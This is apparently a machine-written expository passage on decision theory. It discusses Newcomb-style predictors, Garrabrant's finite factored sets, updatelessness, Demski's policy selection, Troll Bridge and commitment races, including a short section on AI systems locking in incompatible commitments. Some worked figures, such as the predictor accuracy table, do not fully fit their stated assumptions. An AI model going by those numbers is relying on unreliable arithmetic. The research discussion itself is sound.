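That seems right but incomplete. The argument above is a few lines long, while the programs may try an enormous number of proofs before they reach it. In the new order, neither run has to come before the other, since both follow from the proof. But the programs still depend on each other's code. If we replaced one of them with a program that always defects, there would be no proof that it cooperates, and the remaining FairBot would defect.

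### Arrows from fine to coarse

Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the obvious tool for working this out, place coarse descriptions after detailed ones, but Garrabrant needs the coarse ones to come earlier. The film of the attic determines how many boxes the heir takes, but that count doesn't determine most of the film, so the arrow in a causal graph runs from the film to the count.

Suppose we draw an arrow from the count to the film instead. We can then add a second copy of the count, obtained by watching the film. The two copies always agree, so the second adds no new possibilities. But one copy is now before the film and the other is after it, and swapping them would not change any probability. Garrabrant asks what could stop us from swapping them. The heir has the same problem, because she wants to know whether "the number of boxes I take" refers to the copy that comes before the prediction.

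*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty is general. Take several numbers, their average, and a noisy reading of the average. Once you know the average, learning the separate numbers doesn't help you predict the reading. Learning the average doesn't help either if you already know the numbers, because you could have calculated it from them. A causal graph with exactly these independences would imply that the reading is independent of both the numbers and the average. But the reading does depend on them, so no causal graph can represent all of these relationships exactly.

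Beckers and colleagues' work on approximate abstraction avoids the problem by giving each level of detail its own causal model, with a map between them. Garrabrant and colleagues want to put both levels into one model.

### Time from factors

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, replaces the graph with a set of possible worlds and some questions about them, which he calls factors. Each factor divides the worlds according to its answer, and every combination of answers must pick out exactly one world. His simplest example uses two bits, and the attic can supply the same structure. There are four worlds:

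| Her choice | His prediction | Was he right? |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Yes |
| One box | Both | No |
| Both | Both | Yes |
| Both | One box | No |

The factors can be the questions "What does she choose?" and "Was he right?" Each of the four combinations of answers gives one world, as the definition requires. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that is enough to answer it. The history of her choice contains only her choice. The history of the prediction contains both factors, because we need to know what she chose and whether he was right to work out what he predicted.

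One question comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, and strictly before if the other's history also contains more. In this model, her choice therefore comes strictly before his prediction.

The order changes with different factors. If the factors are the prediction and whether it was right, the prediction comes before the choice. If they are the choice and the prediction, neither comes before the other, and whether the prediction was right comes after both. The only other way to factor four worlds is to use the single question of which world it is. All the questions in the table then have the same history, so none is strictly before another.

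Coarse questions are now in the order Garrabrant wanted. Any factors that are enough to answer "What exactly does she do?" are also enough to answer "How many boxes does she take?", so the coarse question is never strictly after the detailed one. The duplicates also disappear, because questions that divide the worlds in the same way are the same question.

Adding a third factor for the hand she uses gives eight worlds and lets us see the whole sequence from *Saving Time*. The history of the choice is {choice}, and that of the notes is {choice, right or wrong}. A full film of the attic that also shows what was in the box has all three factors in its history. So the choice comes before the notes, and the notes come before the film. But if the film shows only her choice and her hand, its history doesn't include whether he was right, and the film comes neither before nor after the notes. The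 action in full detail comes after the prediction only if the details include some effect of the prediction.

### Finding the order from statistics

We chose the factors in these examples, and so chose the order too. Garrabrant's main aim is to infer the order from probabilities. In his model the factors are independent, and his central theorem is that two questions have no factors in common exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. A version of the theorem covers independence given the answer to a third question.

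Suppose the copier and the passport reader are each right 80% of the time. Random faults now reverse 20% of the copier's results, and 75% of the people he meets take one box. The passport reader predicts one box for the Scottish and both boxes for the English, 75% of the people he meets are Scottish, and 80% of each group do as he predicts.

| | Copier | Passport reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right about people who take one box | 80% | 92% |
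| Right about people who take both | 80% | 57% |
| Right when he predicts one box | 92% | 80% |
| Right when he predicts both | 57% | 80% |

Whether the copier is right is independent of what people choose, which fits the model with her choice as a factor. Garrabrant's proof for his two bits then shows that the choice must be strictly before the prediction in every model that fits. Whether the passport reader is right is independent of his prediction, so the same proof puts the prediction strictly before the choice. An ordinary causal analysis of choices and predictions alone would show only that they are correlated, not the direction of causation.

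This agrees with the degrees of dependence. Garrabrant describes a way to suppose something different by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. Suppose the heir takes both boxes and the copier has correctly predicted it. If we change her choice and keep "he was right" fixed, his prediction changes to one box. If he was wrong and we keep that fixed, changing her choice also changes his prediction. Since he is right 80% of the time about either choice, d is 0.6. With the passport reader, her choice isn't a factor, and "suppose she had chosen differently" could mean that she had a different passport or that she didn't behave like most of her compatriots. If she keeps her passport fixed, as she should, d is 0.

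The result is encouraging, but the method can fail if the independence is a coincidence. A predictor who reads a gene could have exactly the same record as the copier if the gene happened to match the choices of 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both. We would then wrongly infer that the choice comes before his prediction.

A causal decision theorist can also reply with a case in which everyone has had a predisposition since birth that always determines how many boxes they take. In the factored set, the choice and the predisposition divide the worlds in the same way, so they are one question. The statistics can't show whether the copier's prediction comes after the heir's decision today or after the predisposition she had decades ago, which is the distinction that matters to the causal decision theorist. Merging the two copies of a coarse fact removes the swapping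 problem, but it also removes the difference that the two sides disagree about.

### Infinite sets and fixed outputs

Garrabrant's results are for finite sets, and it isn't clear how to define history when there are infinitely many factors. Suppose each factor is one toss in an endless series of coin tosses, and the question is whether heads comes up only finitely often. We could ignore any one toss and still find the answer from the rest. So if the history contains only the tosses we can't do without, it is empty, and the question counts as independent of everything, including itself. The question is also a problem for Nesov's approach, because no finite record of the tosses could confirm or refute an answer. Garrabrant suggests three ways to extend his definitions and prefers one that merges the factors into finitely many groups. In 2024, he and his colleagues restated the theory with a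 neater proof of the central theorem and a comparison with causal graphs, but still for finite sets.

Nobody knew in 2021, either, whether any procedure could always determine if a given list of independences implies that one question comes before another. A computer could check every model up to some size, but nobody had shown how large a model it would need to check.

The heir's own algorithm is a harder case. We could treat her choice as a factor above because different people choose differently. But a fixed function with a fixed input has the same output in every possible world. We need no factors to determine this output, so its history is empty. The output is then before everything and independent of everything, and no prediction could depend on it. To give it a nonempty history, we would have to include worlds in which the function has a different output, and those worlds are impossible.

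Garrabrant had hoped to use the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to outputs it hasn't yet computed. He wrote that factored sets seem much closer than Pearl's graphs to making this work, but "still far from ready". One obstacle arises with two distant binary digits of π. Before computing them, a logical inductor would treat their four possible combinations as about equally likely. It would therefore give about even odds that the first digit is 1, that the second is 1, and that the two match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. No factored set can represent all three independences, because the third fact, being determined by the other two, would have no factors at all if it shared none with either of them. Garrabrant expects such cases to come up often in logical induction.

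## Agents that know more than the predictions made of them

A logical inductor can treat an output as open only until it computes that output, and the heir has a similar problem. Her great-grandfather modelled a simpler person than the one who climbs to the attic on her eighteenth birthday. That simpler person hadn't read about Newcomb's problem or worked out how he probably reached his prediction. If the heir acts on what she has learned since, she may do something he couldn't foresee and make his prediction wrong. To do what the simpler person would have done, she has to ignore what she knows.

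Suppose she reaches a first verdict and then has second thoughts. If her first verdict is one box, there is an 80% chance that he predicted one box, but her second thoughts have no connection with his notes. Sticking to one box is then worth $800,000 and switching to both is worth $801,000, so it seems that she should switch. But everyone who thinks this far will see the same thing, and an old man who knew that would have ignored their first verdicts and left the opaque box empty. Her second thoughts gain her $1,000 only if he didn't allow for them, and otherwise they may cost her the million.

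### Computing what the predictor concluded

Gary Drescher described a problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the great-grandfather worked out his prediction by hand and left the working behind with the last line missing. The heir can finish it on her phone. Whichever answer she gets, taking both boxes will pay $1,000 more than taking one, so she decides to take both.

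The old man couldn't have simulated her phone, but he could follow that argument. He therefore expected her to take both boxes, the working came out as "both", and she got $1,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a similar case, in which the predictor's stronger axioms gave it a short way to work out the agent's decision. An heir without a phone might have reasoned that the old man's conclusion would match her own, taken one box and got the million, so the extra computing power seems to have left this heir with less money.

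Her arithmetic is correct. If she made a mistake, it was to hold his conclusion fixed while varying her act, which makes d zero. His conclusion depended on how she would respond to it. If her rule had been to take one box whatever his working showed, he could have followed that too, and his conclusion would have been "one box". If she varies her rule instead of her act, d is close to 1. The definition of d doesn't settle whether she should vary her act or her rule, just as it didn't settle the case of the predictor who counts earlier games.

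The story is consistent, even though he foresees her choice and she treats his prediction as settled. His prediction is correct, and exactly one outcome, a bad one, fits her way of choosing.

Finishing the calculation has the same effect as hearing the prediction from the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that a predictor who reveals predictions can control agents who act as predicted, by choosing which self-fulfilling prediction to announce. But the agent's choice of how to respond to each prediction determines which ones would be self-fulfilling. If the heir takes one box whatever she hears, the only accurate prediction the predictor can give her is "one box".

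### The hitchhiker's second thoughts

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which knowing more is even more dangerous. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and nobody can enforce the payment. Once in town, she is safe whether or not she pays, so she would gain nothing by paying. A causal agent therefore keeps her money, and so does an evidential agent, because she already knows that he gave her the ride. If the driver can tell in advance that a traveller will reason like this, he leaves her to die.

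In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. He judges the traveller's face from his experience of other people, whose ways of deciding resemble hers, rather than by running her algorithm. A fact about how faces correlate with behaviour, much earlier in logical time, links his judgment to what she will do in town.

Suppose the hitchhiker's life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver picks up 80% of the people who would pay the $1,000 and 20% of those who wouldn't. Being someone who pays is then worth 0.8 × $999,000 = $799,200, and being someone who refuses is worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. In general, if a is the chance of a ride for someone who would pay, and d is how much higher that is than the chance for someone who wouldn't, paying is the better policy when d is above a/1,000. This threshold is so low that paying would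 be better even if the driver were very poor at reading faces.

However, he reads her face in the desert, before she decides in town whether to pay. One commenter on Demski's version imagined that Ekman has already caught the traveller lying about her intention to pay. She could repeat the promise, and perhaps he wouldn't detect the lie this time, but she would be the same person who lied a moment ago. She needs to show him that she has learned from logically earlier travellers, some of whom took the ride and didn't pay, after which drivers learned to leave others behind, and that she won't change her mind during the ride, when she will have time to think. The commenter says she should already be in the logical future of her decision to pay, even though she hasn't yet made it in ordinary time.

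A sincere face predicts payment only if sincere people still pay after thinking it over. Suppose the trip costs the driver $300. He gains on average by driving people with a given kind of face if more than 30% of them pay. A traveller who thinks of a new excuse in the car, without her face showing it, gets to town and keeps the $1,000 she would have paid. But this works only while enough others still pay. If more than 70% of sincere travellers think of the excuse, a sincere face is no longer worth $300 to the driver, and he stops driving anyone.

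### Choosing as if before the news

An updateless agent would take one box after finishing the working and pay the driver in town, because she would have chosen those policies beforehand. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this approach's appeal with a card game that doesn't need an unusual predictor. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob faces a separate penalty that makes it best for him to state what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

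| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice always shows low cards, Bob knows a hidden card is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. If she never shows a card, he can only say one half. When she holds a low card, she would save 25 cents by showing it. But if she reasons that way, she can't keep a high card secret, so an updateless Alice keeps the low card hidden.

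The game is equivalent to Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which has the same structure as Demski's unenforceable bet on a coin. In Martín Soto's version, from *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a stranger tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 on heads. On tails, he gives you $1,000 if he has worked out that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth (−$100 + $1,000)/2 = $450, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

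Soto says the stranger only has to predict better than chance to create the problem, but with his own figures this isn't quite right. Paying improves the average result only if d × $1,000 is more than $100, so d must be above 0.1. A stranger who is equally reliable about payers and refusers would therefore need to be right more than 55% of the time. A larger prize would lower that threshold.

The most obvious drawback of updateless choice is that the agent gives up money for the sake of cases she knows didn't happen. In MacAskill's example, the person looking at the bomb would give up her life for the sake of such cases.

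Another drawback is that the earlier self has to know enough to choose a policy. Demski and Garrabrant say that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Alice can do this because there are only two cards. An embedded agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't have planned for all of them.

This is harder still when the news is mathematical. The stranger could replace the coin with a distant digit of π and ask for $100 if the digit is even. Before you calculate the digit, you should want to be someone who pays. But there was a time when you didn't know whether 7 is odd. Should you now pay a stranger who says he would have rewarded you if 7 had been even? An updateless agent must judge from some point in her past, and the earlier that point is, the less she understood when choosing her policy. Alice could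 leave an instruction for each card, but nobody can leave one for each theorem she might prove, so she would have to leave a program that can reason better than she can and trust it.

### Letting an early version choose the policy

Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor at two stages:

1. Run the inductor for a short time, f(n).
2. Use its probabilities at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that takes in the inductor's later probabilities and returns an act.
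3. Run the inductor for the full time, n.
4. Give the later probabilities to the policy, and do what it says.

So the early version decides how the agent will use its later knowledge, without having that knowledge.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, this works if the predictor has more time than f(n), even if he has much less than n. He can work out which policy the agent chooses, so the early version of the agent expects him to respond to that choice. If he puts money in the box in proportion to his confidence that the agent will take one box, the best policy is always to take one box. If he fills the box whenever he is at least 95% confident, the agent can take one box 96% of the time and average $1,000,040. The late version of the agent can see exactly what he predicted and still follows the policy.

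This partly answers how influence survives approximation. The great-grandfather couldn't have followed everything the heir would think in the attic, but he didn't need to if some simple part of her settled the policy and nothing she thought of later overrode it. Her policy would then correspond to Garrabrant's coarse description, and a rough impression such as "she keeps her word" could be accurate about it.

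Demski nevertheless calls the method a dirty trick. His results concern only the agent's long-run behavior, and the theory doesn't specify how early the choice should be. If it is too early, the inductor's beliefs are chaotic, and if it is too late, they already include what the inductor was supposed to ignore. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay up on easier mathematical coins, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

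Richard Ngo asked in the comments why an even earlier version couldn't choose how the early version would choose. Soto replied that extra stages can help in particular cases, but that the first version in the chain would still make silly decisions. Another commenter asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and immediately decide how to respond to them. Demski answered that its first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging.

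Sometimes the agent knows too much from the beginning. In one of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if the creator can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. An early version that doesn't know whether it exists will choose to plant them. But if the inductor starts with sense data, or with axioms about the agent itself, even the early version may be able to tell that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant them. The hitchhiker in town would have to judge from a time when she didn't know whether she would survive, but that time is at least in her actual past.

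Policy selection also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows it up if the agent is crossing only because it is exploring, or trying something at random. Demski sketches the argument:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing gets the bridge blown up.
2. Once the early version has had time to find the proof, it expects crossing to go badly.
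3. So if the agent crosses, it must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if the statement "crossing gets the bridge blown up" is provable, it is true.

The statement is provable by Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent finds the proof and stays off the bridge except when it explores, and then the bridge does blow up. Making f grow more slowly only delays this. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it because the result holds only for "sufficiently large" times, and Löb's theorem is easy to misapply in such cases.

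Demski thinks that an agent can get useful conditionals by going back to an earlier state and asking what would probably follow from each policy. The answers depend on which earlier state it uses, and none of them is uniquely correct. If he is right, there may be no single d for the attic. The heir's influence would be large judged from a state in which she hadn't worked out the prediction, and zero judged from her current state.

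### Conceding the influence

An agent could instead accept that she loses her influence once she knows the prediction. Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. He says the rational choice is to take both, because that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take one usually end up richer. An agent who finishes the old man's working is in effectively the same position, because she then knows what the opaque box contains.

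This response is simple, and the agent never has to act against what she knows. Philosophers call one version of it sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and makes only plans she will carry out. Since the hitchhiker knows she won't pay in town, she doesn't plan to. A commenter on Soto's essay pointed out that such an agent is perfectly consistent over time, although Soto had described agents who don't pay on heads as in conflict with their earlier selves.

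Wei Dai replied that the agent still wouldn't want to stay as she is. Before the coin lands, she would rewrite herself, if she could, as an agent who pays. Soto said he had meant this by instability, since an agent is stable only if she never needs to bind herself. The commenter thought this begged the question, because it is unclear why needing to bind oneself should be a defect in a way of choosing. People often bind themselves by signing contracts, and they don't take this to show that their decision theory has failed.

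How much the agent loses depends on what else she can do. If the hitchhiker can hand over a $1,000 watch as a deposit, she gets her ride and needs no special decision theory. If she has nothing to hand over and the driver reads faces well, she dies. The heir can't use a deposit or a contract, because her great-grandfather filled the box before she could have offered either.

### Races to commit

When two agents can model each other, each may do best to fix its choice before learning the other's. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Between two such agents, the one who commits first can largely control the other.

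In the game of chicken, suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −100 if they crash. Each driver can either commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, or wait and look. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed, and if both wait, both swerve. If p is the probability that the other driver has committed, committing is worth 10 − 110p and waiting is worth −p, so committing is better when p is below about 9%. If each driver thinks the other is that unlikely to commit, they both commit and crash.

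Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when committing, and needn't match the order in time. An agent might learn of the other's commitment by watching him, or by simulating him to see what he would do. Even by thinking in general terms about what someone in his position would do, she could learn something she'd rather not know, because she might then have to adapt to it. So she has a reason to stop thinking early, even though more thought would help her choose a sensible commitment. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once.

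The commitments can conflict even if they aren't aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the other by the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose they are dividing ten acres of land, neither gets any without an agreement, and the second agent can use at most five. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives them five acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets 6⅔ acres and the second gets 3⅓. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, they demand 11⅔ acres between them and end up fighting, even though both could sincerely call their demands fair.

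An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they are under pressure to commit before they have become that wise. He says that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

The great-grandfather's case is much milder, because he isn't bargaining with the heir and no early commitment of hers could hurt him. The hitchhiker's case is closer to a race. Suppose she could commit to paying at most $10 before the driver had settled on a price, and he knew it. If he cared only about money, he would accept any amount above his costs. But if he had already committed to charging $1,000, he would refuse her offer and she would die.

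### Which knowledge to leave unused

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that these cases involve an unavoidable trade-off. An agent who lets her acts depend on a fact can respond better to it, but others can exploit that dependence. Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off. If that decision depends on everything she has learned, others can exploit it too, and if it doesn't, she is following an earlier policy.

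Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because she can learn whatever she likes and still respond as her past self would have wanted. This seems right about the heir, who can finish the working and still take one box. Soto agreed, but said that he had meant a different trade-off, about whether to let a future act depend on a future fact. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't tell the agent which policy to choose. She has to decide using the beliefs she starts with, and agents who start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

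They also disagreed about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Soto points out that a stronger Go player will find it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Coordination may be like playing the copy, since cleverer agents find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to cheat. He admits that the gains from cooperation might grow faster, so his argument shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee success, not that clever agents will fail.

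Another participant proposed drawing the line between observations and computations. An agent would ignore how a coin landed when choosing her policy, but would use everything she had calculated. She would pay the hitchhiker's driver and never have a reason to avoid thinking. She would lose out in muggings that use digits of π, but the participant thought these would be rare. Soto objected that philosophers since Quine have doubted that there is a sharp line between facts known by reasoning and facts known by observation. Soto added that even if all agents drew the same line, some might still gain by making commitments before they had done certain calculations.

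Another drawback of the proposal is that it helps the hitchhiker but not the heir with a phone in Agent Simulates Predictor. The heir learns the prediction by calculation, and if she uses everything she has calculated, she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

"Open-minded" updatelessness is meant for agents who later think of possibilities they had missed. Such an agent revises her starting beliefs to include the new possibilities, then follows the policy that looks best given those revised beliefs. Soto thinks this doesn't remove the trade-off and only helps identify the safer commitments. A defender answered that if the agent knows of a specific way the policy could hurt her, the policy can include an instruction to stop following it. If she knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that the policy will do more harm than good. This is reasonable advice for one agent, but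 two agents who follow it may already have made incompatible commitments.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* draws the line more precisely, using an example with two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, a predictor asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, he gives her $2, provided she would have paid had it been 0. The question is whether she should look at the first bit before choosing her policy.

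If she doesn't look and always pays, she averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If she looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If she sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so she should refuse and get nothing. Looking therefore raises her average to $0.625.

This assumes that the predictor leaves the first bit as it really was when he asks what she would have done if the second bit had been 0. If he instead always sets the first bit to 0, he always finds that she would refuse. She then never gets the $2, but still pays $1 in the one case in eight where the real bits are 1 and 0. She loses 12.5 cents on average and would have done better to choose her policy without looking.

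The general theorem divides the facts into two groups. It assumes that the agent's reward depends only on how she would respond to facts in the first group and on how those facts turn out, and that no predictor ever imagines a fact in the second group coming out differently. Under these assumptions, learning the facts in the second group before choosing a policy never lowers her expected reward. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite apply to logical inductors.

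The heir can therefore safely use anything her great-grandfather would have held fixed when he imagined her choosing, such as her nationality. She shouldn't let his conclusion affect her choice, because he didn't hold it fixed. But the theorem requires her to know what was in his imagined scenario, and a rough impression of someone's character may not contain a definite scenario.

The same essay questions whether there is a fact about what an agent would have believed if a digit of π had been different. Two advanced agents might both know that the digit is 1, one having calculated it by well-known methods and the other by obscure ones. To find out what they would do if it were 0, a predictor alters the well-known calculations and simulates each agent. The agent who relies on those calculations now believes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. The agent who relies on the obscure methods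 still believes it is 1, realises that she must be in an imagined scenario, and pays. The predictor then rewards only the second agent, though in reality both have the same knowledge. This suggests that with mathematical coins, the result depends much more on how the predictor builds his model than on any real fact about impossible worlds.

The debate about commitment races now mostly concerns AI systems, because they may be able to bind themselves more credibly than people can. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from ending in disaster. *CLR's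 Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes both a benefit and a risk of commitment. If AI systems can commit credibly, each could promise to cooperate only with others that have made the same promise, as programs that read each other's code can, but they could also lock in demands that can't all be met.

### Agents that learn about themselves

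All this assumes that the agent can reason about her own policy. She might instead try to learn the right one from experience. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that estimate the value of each act and come to favour the acts with higher estimates. They proved that in Newcomb-like problems such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only acts that are best given that the agent has that policy.

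Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's current probability of taking one box. If the learner always takes one box, the opaque box is always full, and a rare experiment with taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. So always taking one box isn't ratifiable. Mixing the two acts isn't either, since at any mixture taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average than taking one. The learner can only settle on always taking both boxes, which pays $1,000.

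The theorem limits which policies the learner can converge to, but doesn't guarantee that it will converge at all. The example also depends on a predictor who responds to the learner's general tendencies and can't foresee individual experiments. If he could foresee those too, the learner would find that taking one box pays more. A rough model of somebody's character captures tendencies better than single acts, so the great-grandfather is more like the predictor in the example than one who foresees every experiment. The learner repeats the heir's mistake with the phone. It finds out what each act pays while the prediction stays the same, and loses the influence it had through its policy.

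Other formal work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which gives some probability to every computable environment and plans by exhaustive search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) describes a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces the exhaustive search with learned predictions of its own actions. But like AIXI, Self-AIXI exchanges actions and observations with an environment it isn't part of, so the theory doesn't include a model of the agent held by someone in that environment.

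AIXI's guarantees depend on assumptions that are far removed from the attic. According to *Embedded Agency*, AIXI's predictions do nearly as well as those of any computable predictor, even if the true environment isn't among its hypotheses. The known results about its actions need stronger assumptions. One assumes that the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's own prior, which makes AIXI optimal almost by definition. Another shows that a variant that randomises some of its actions does well in the long run in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers. AIXI itself isn't computable, so no environment that contains AIXI is among its hypotheses.

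Game theorists have a similar condition, called a grain of truth, for players who learn about each other. Each player must give nonzero probability to the other's actual behavior. The heir might be able to meet this condition, since she can finish her great-grandfather's calculations. He can't meet it if his model can't represent the ideas she has had since. An accurate forecast of her choice would then have to come from something simpler that her later thinking doesn't change.
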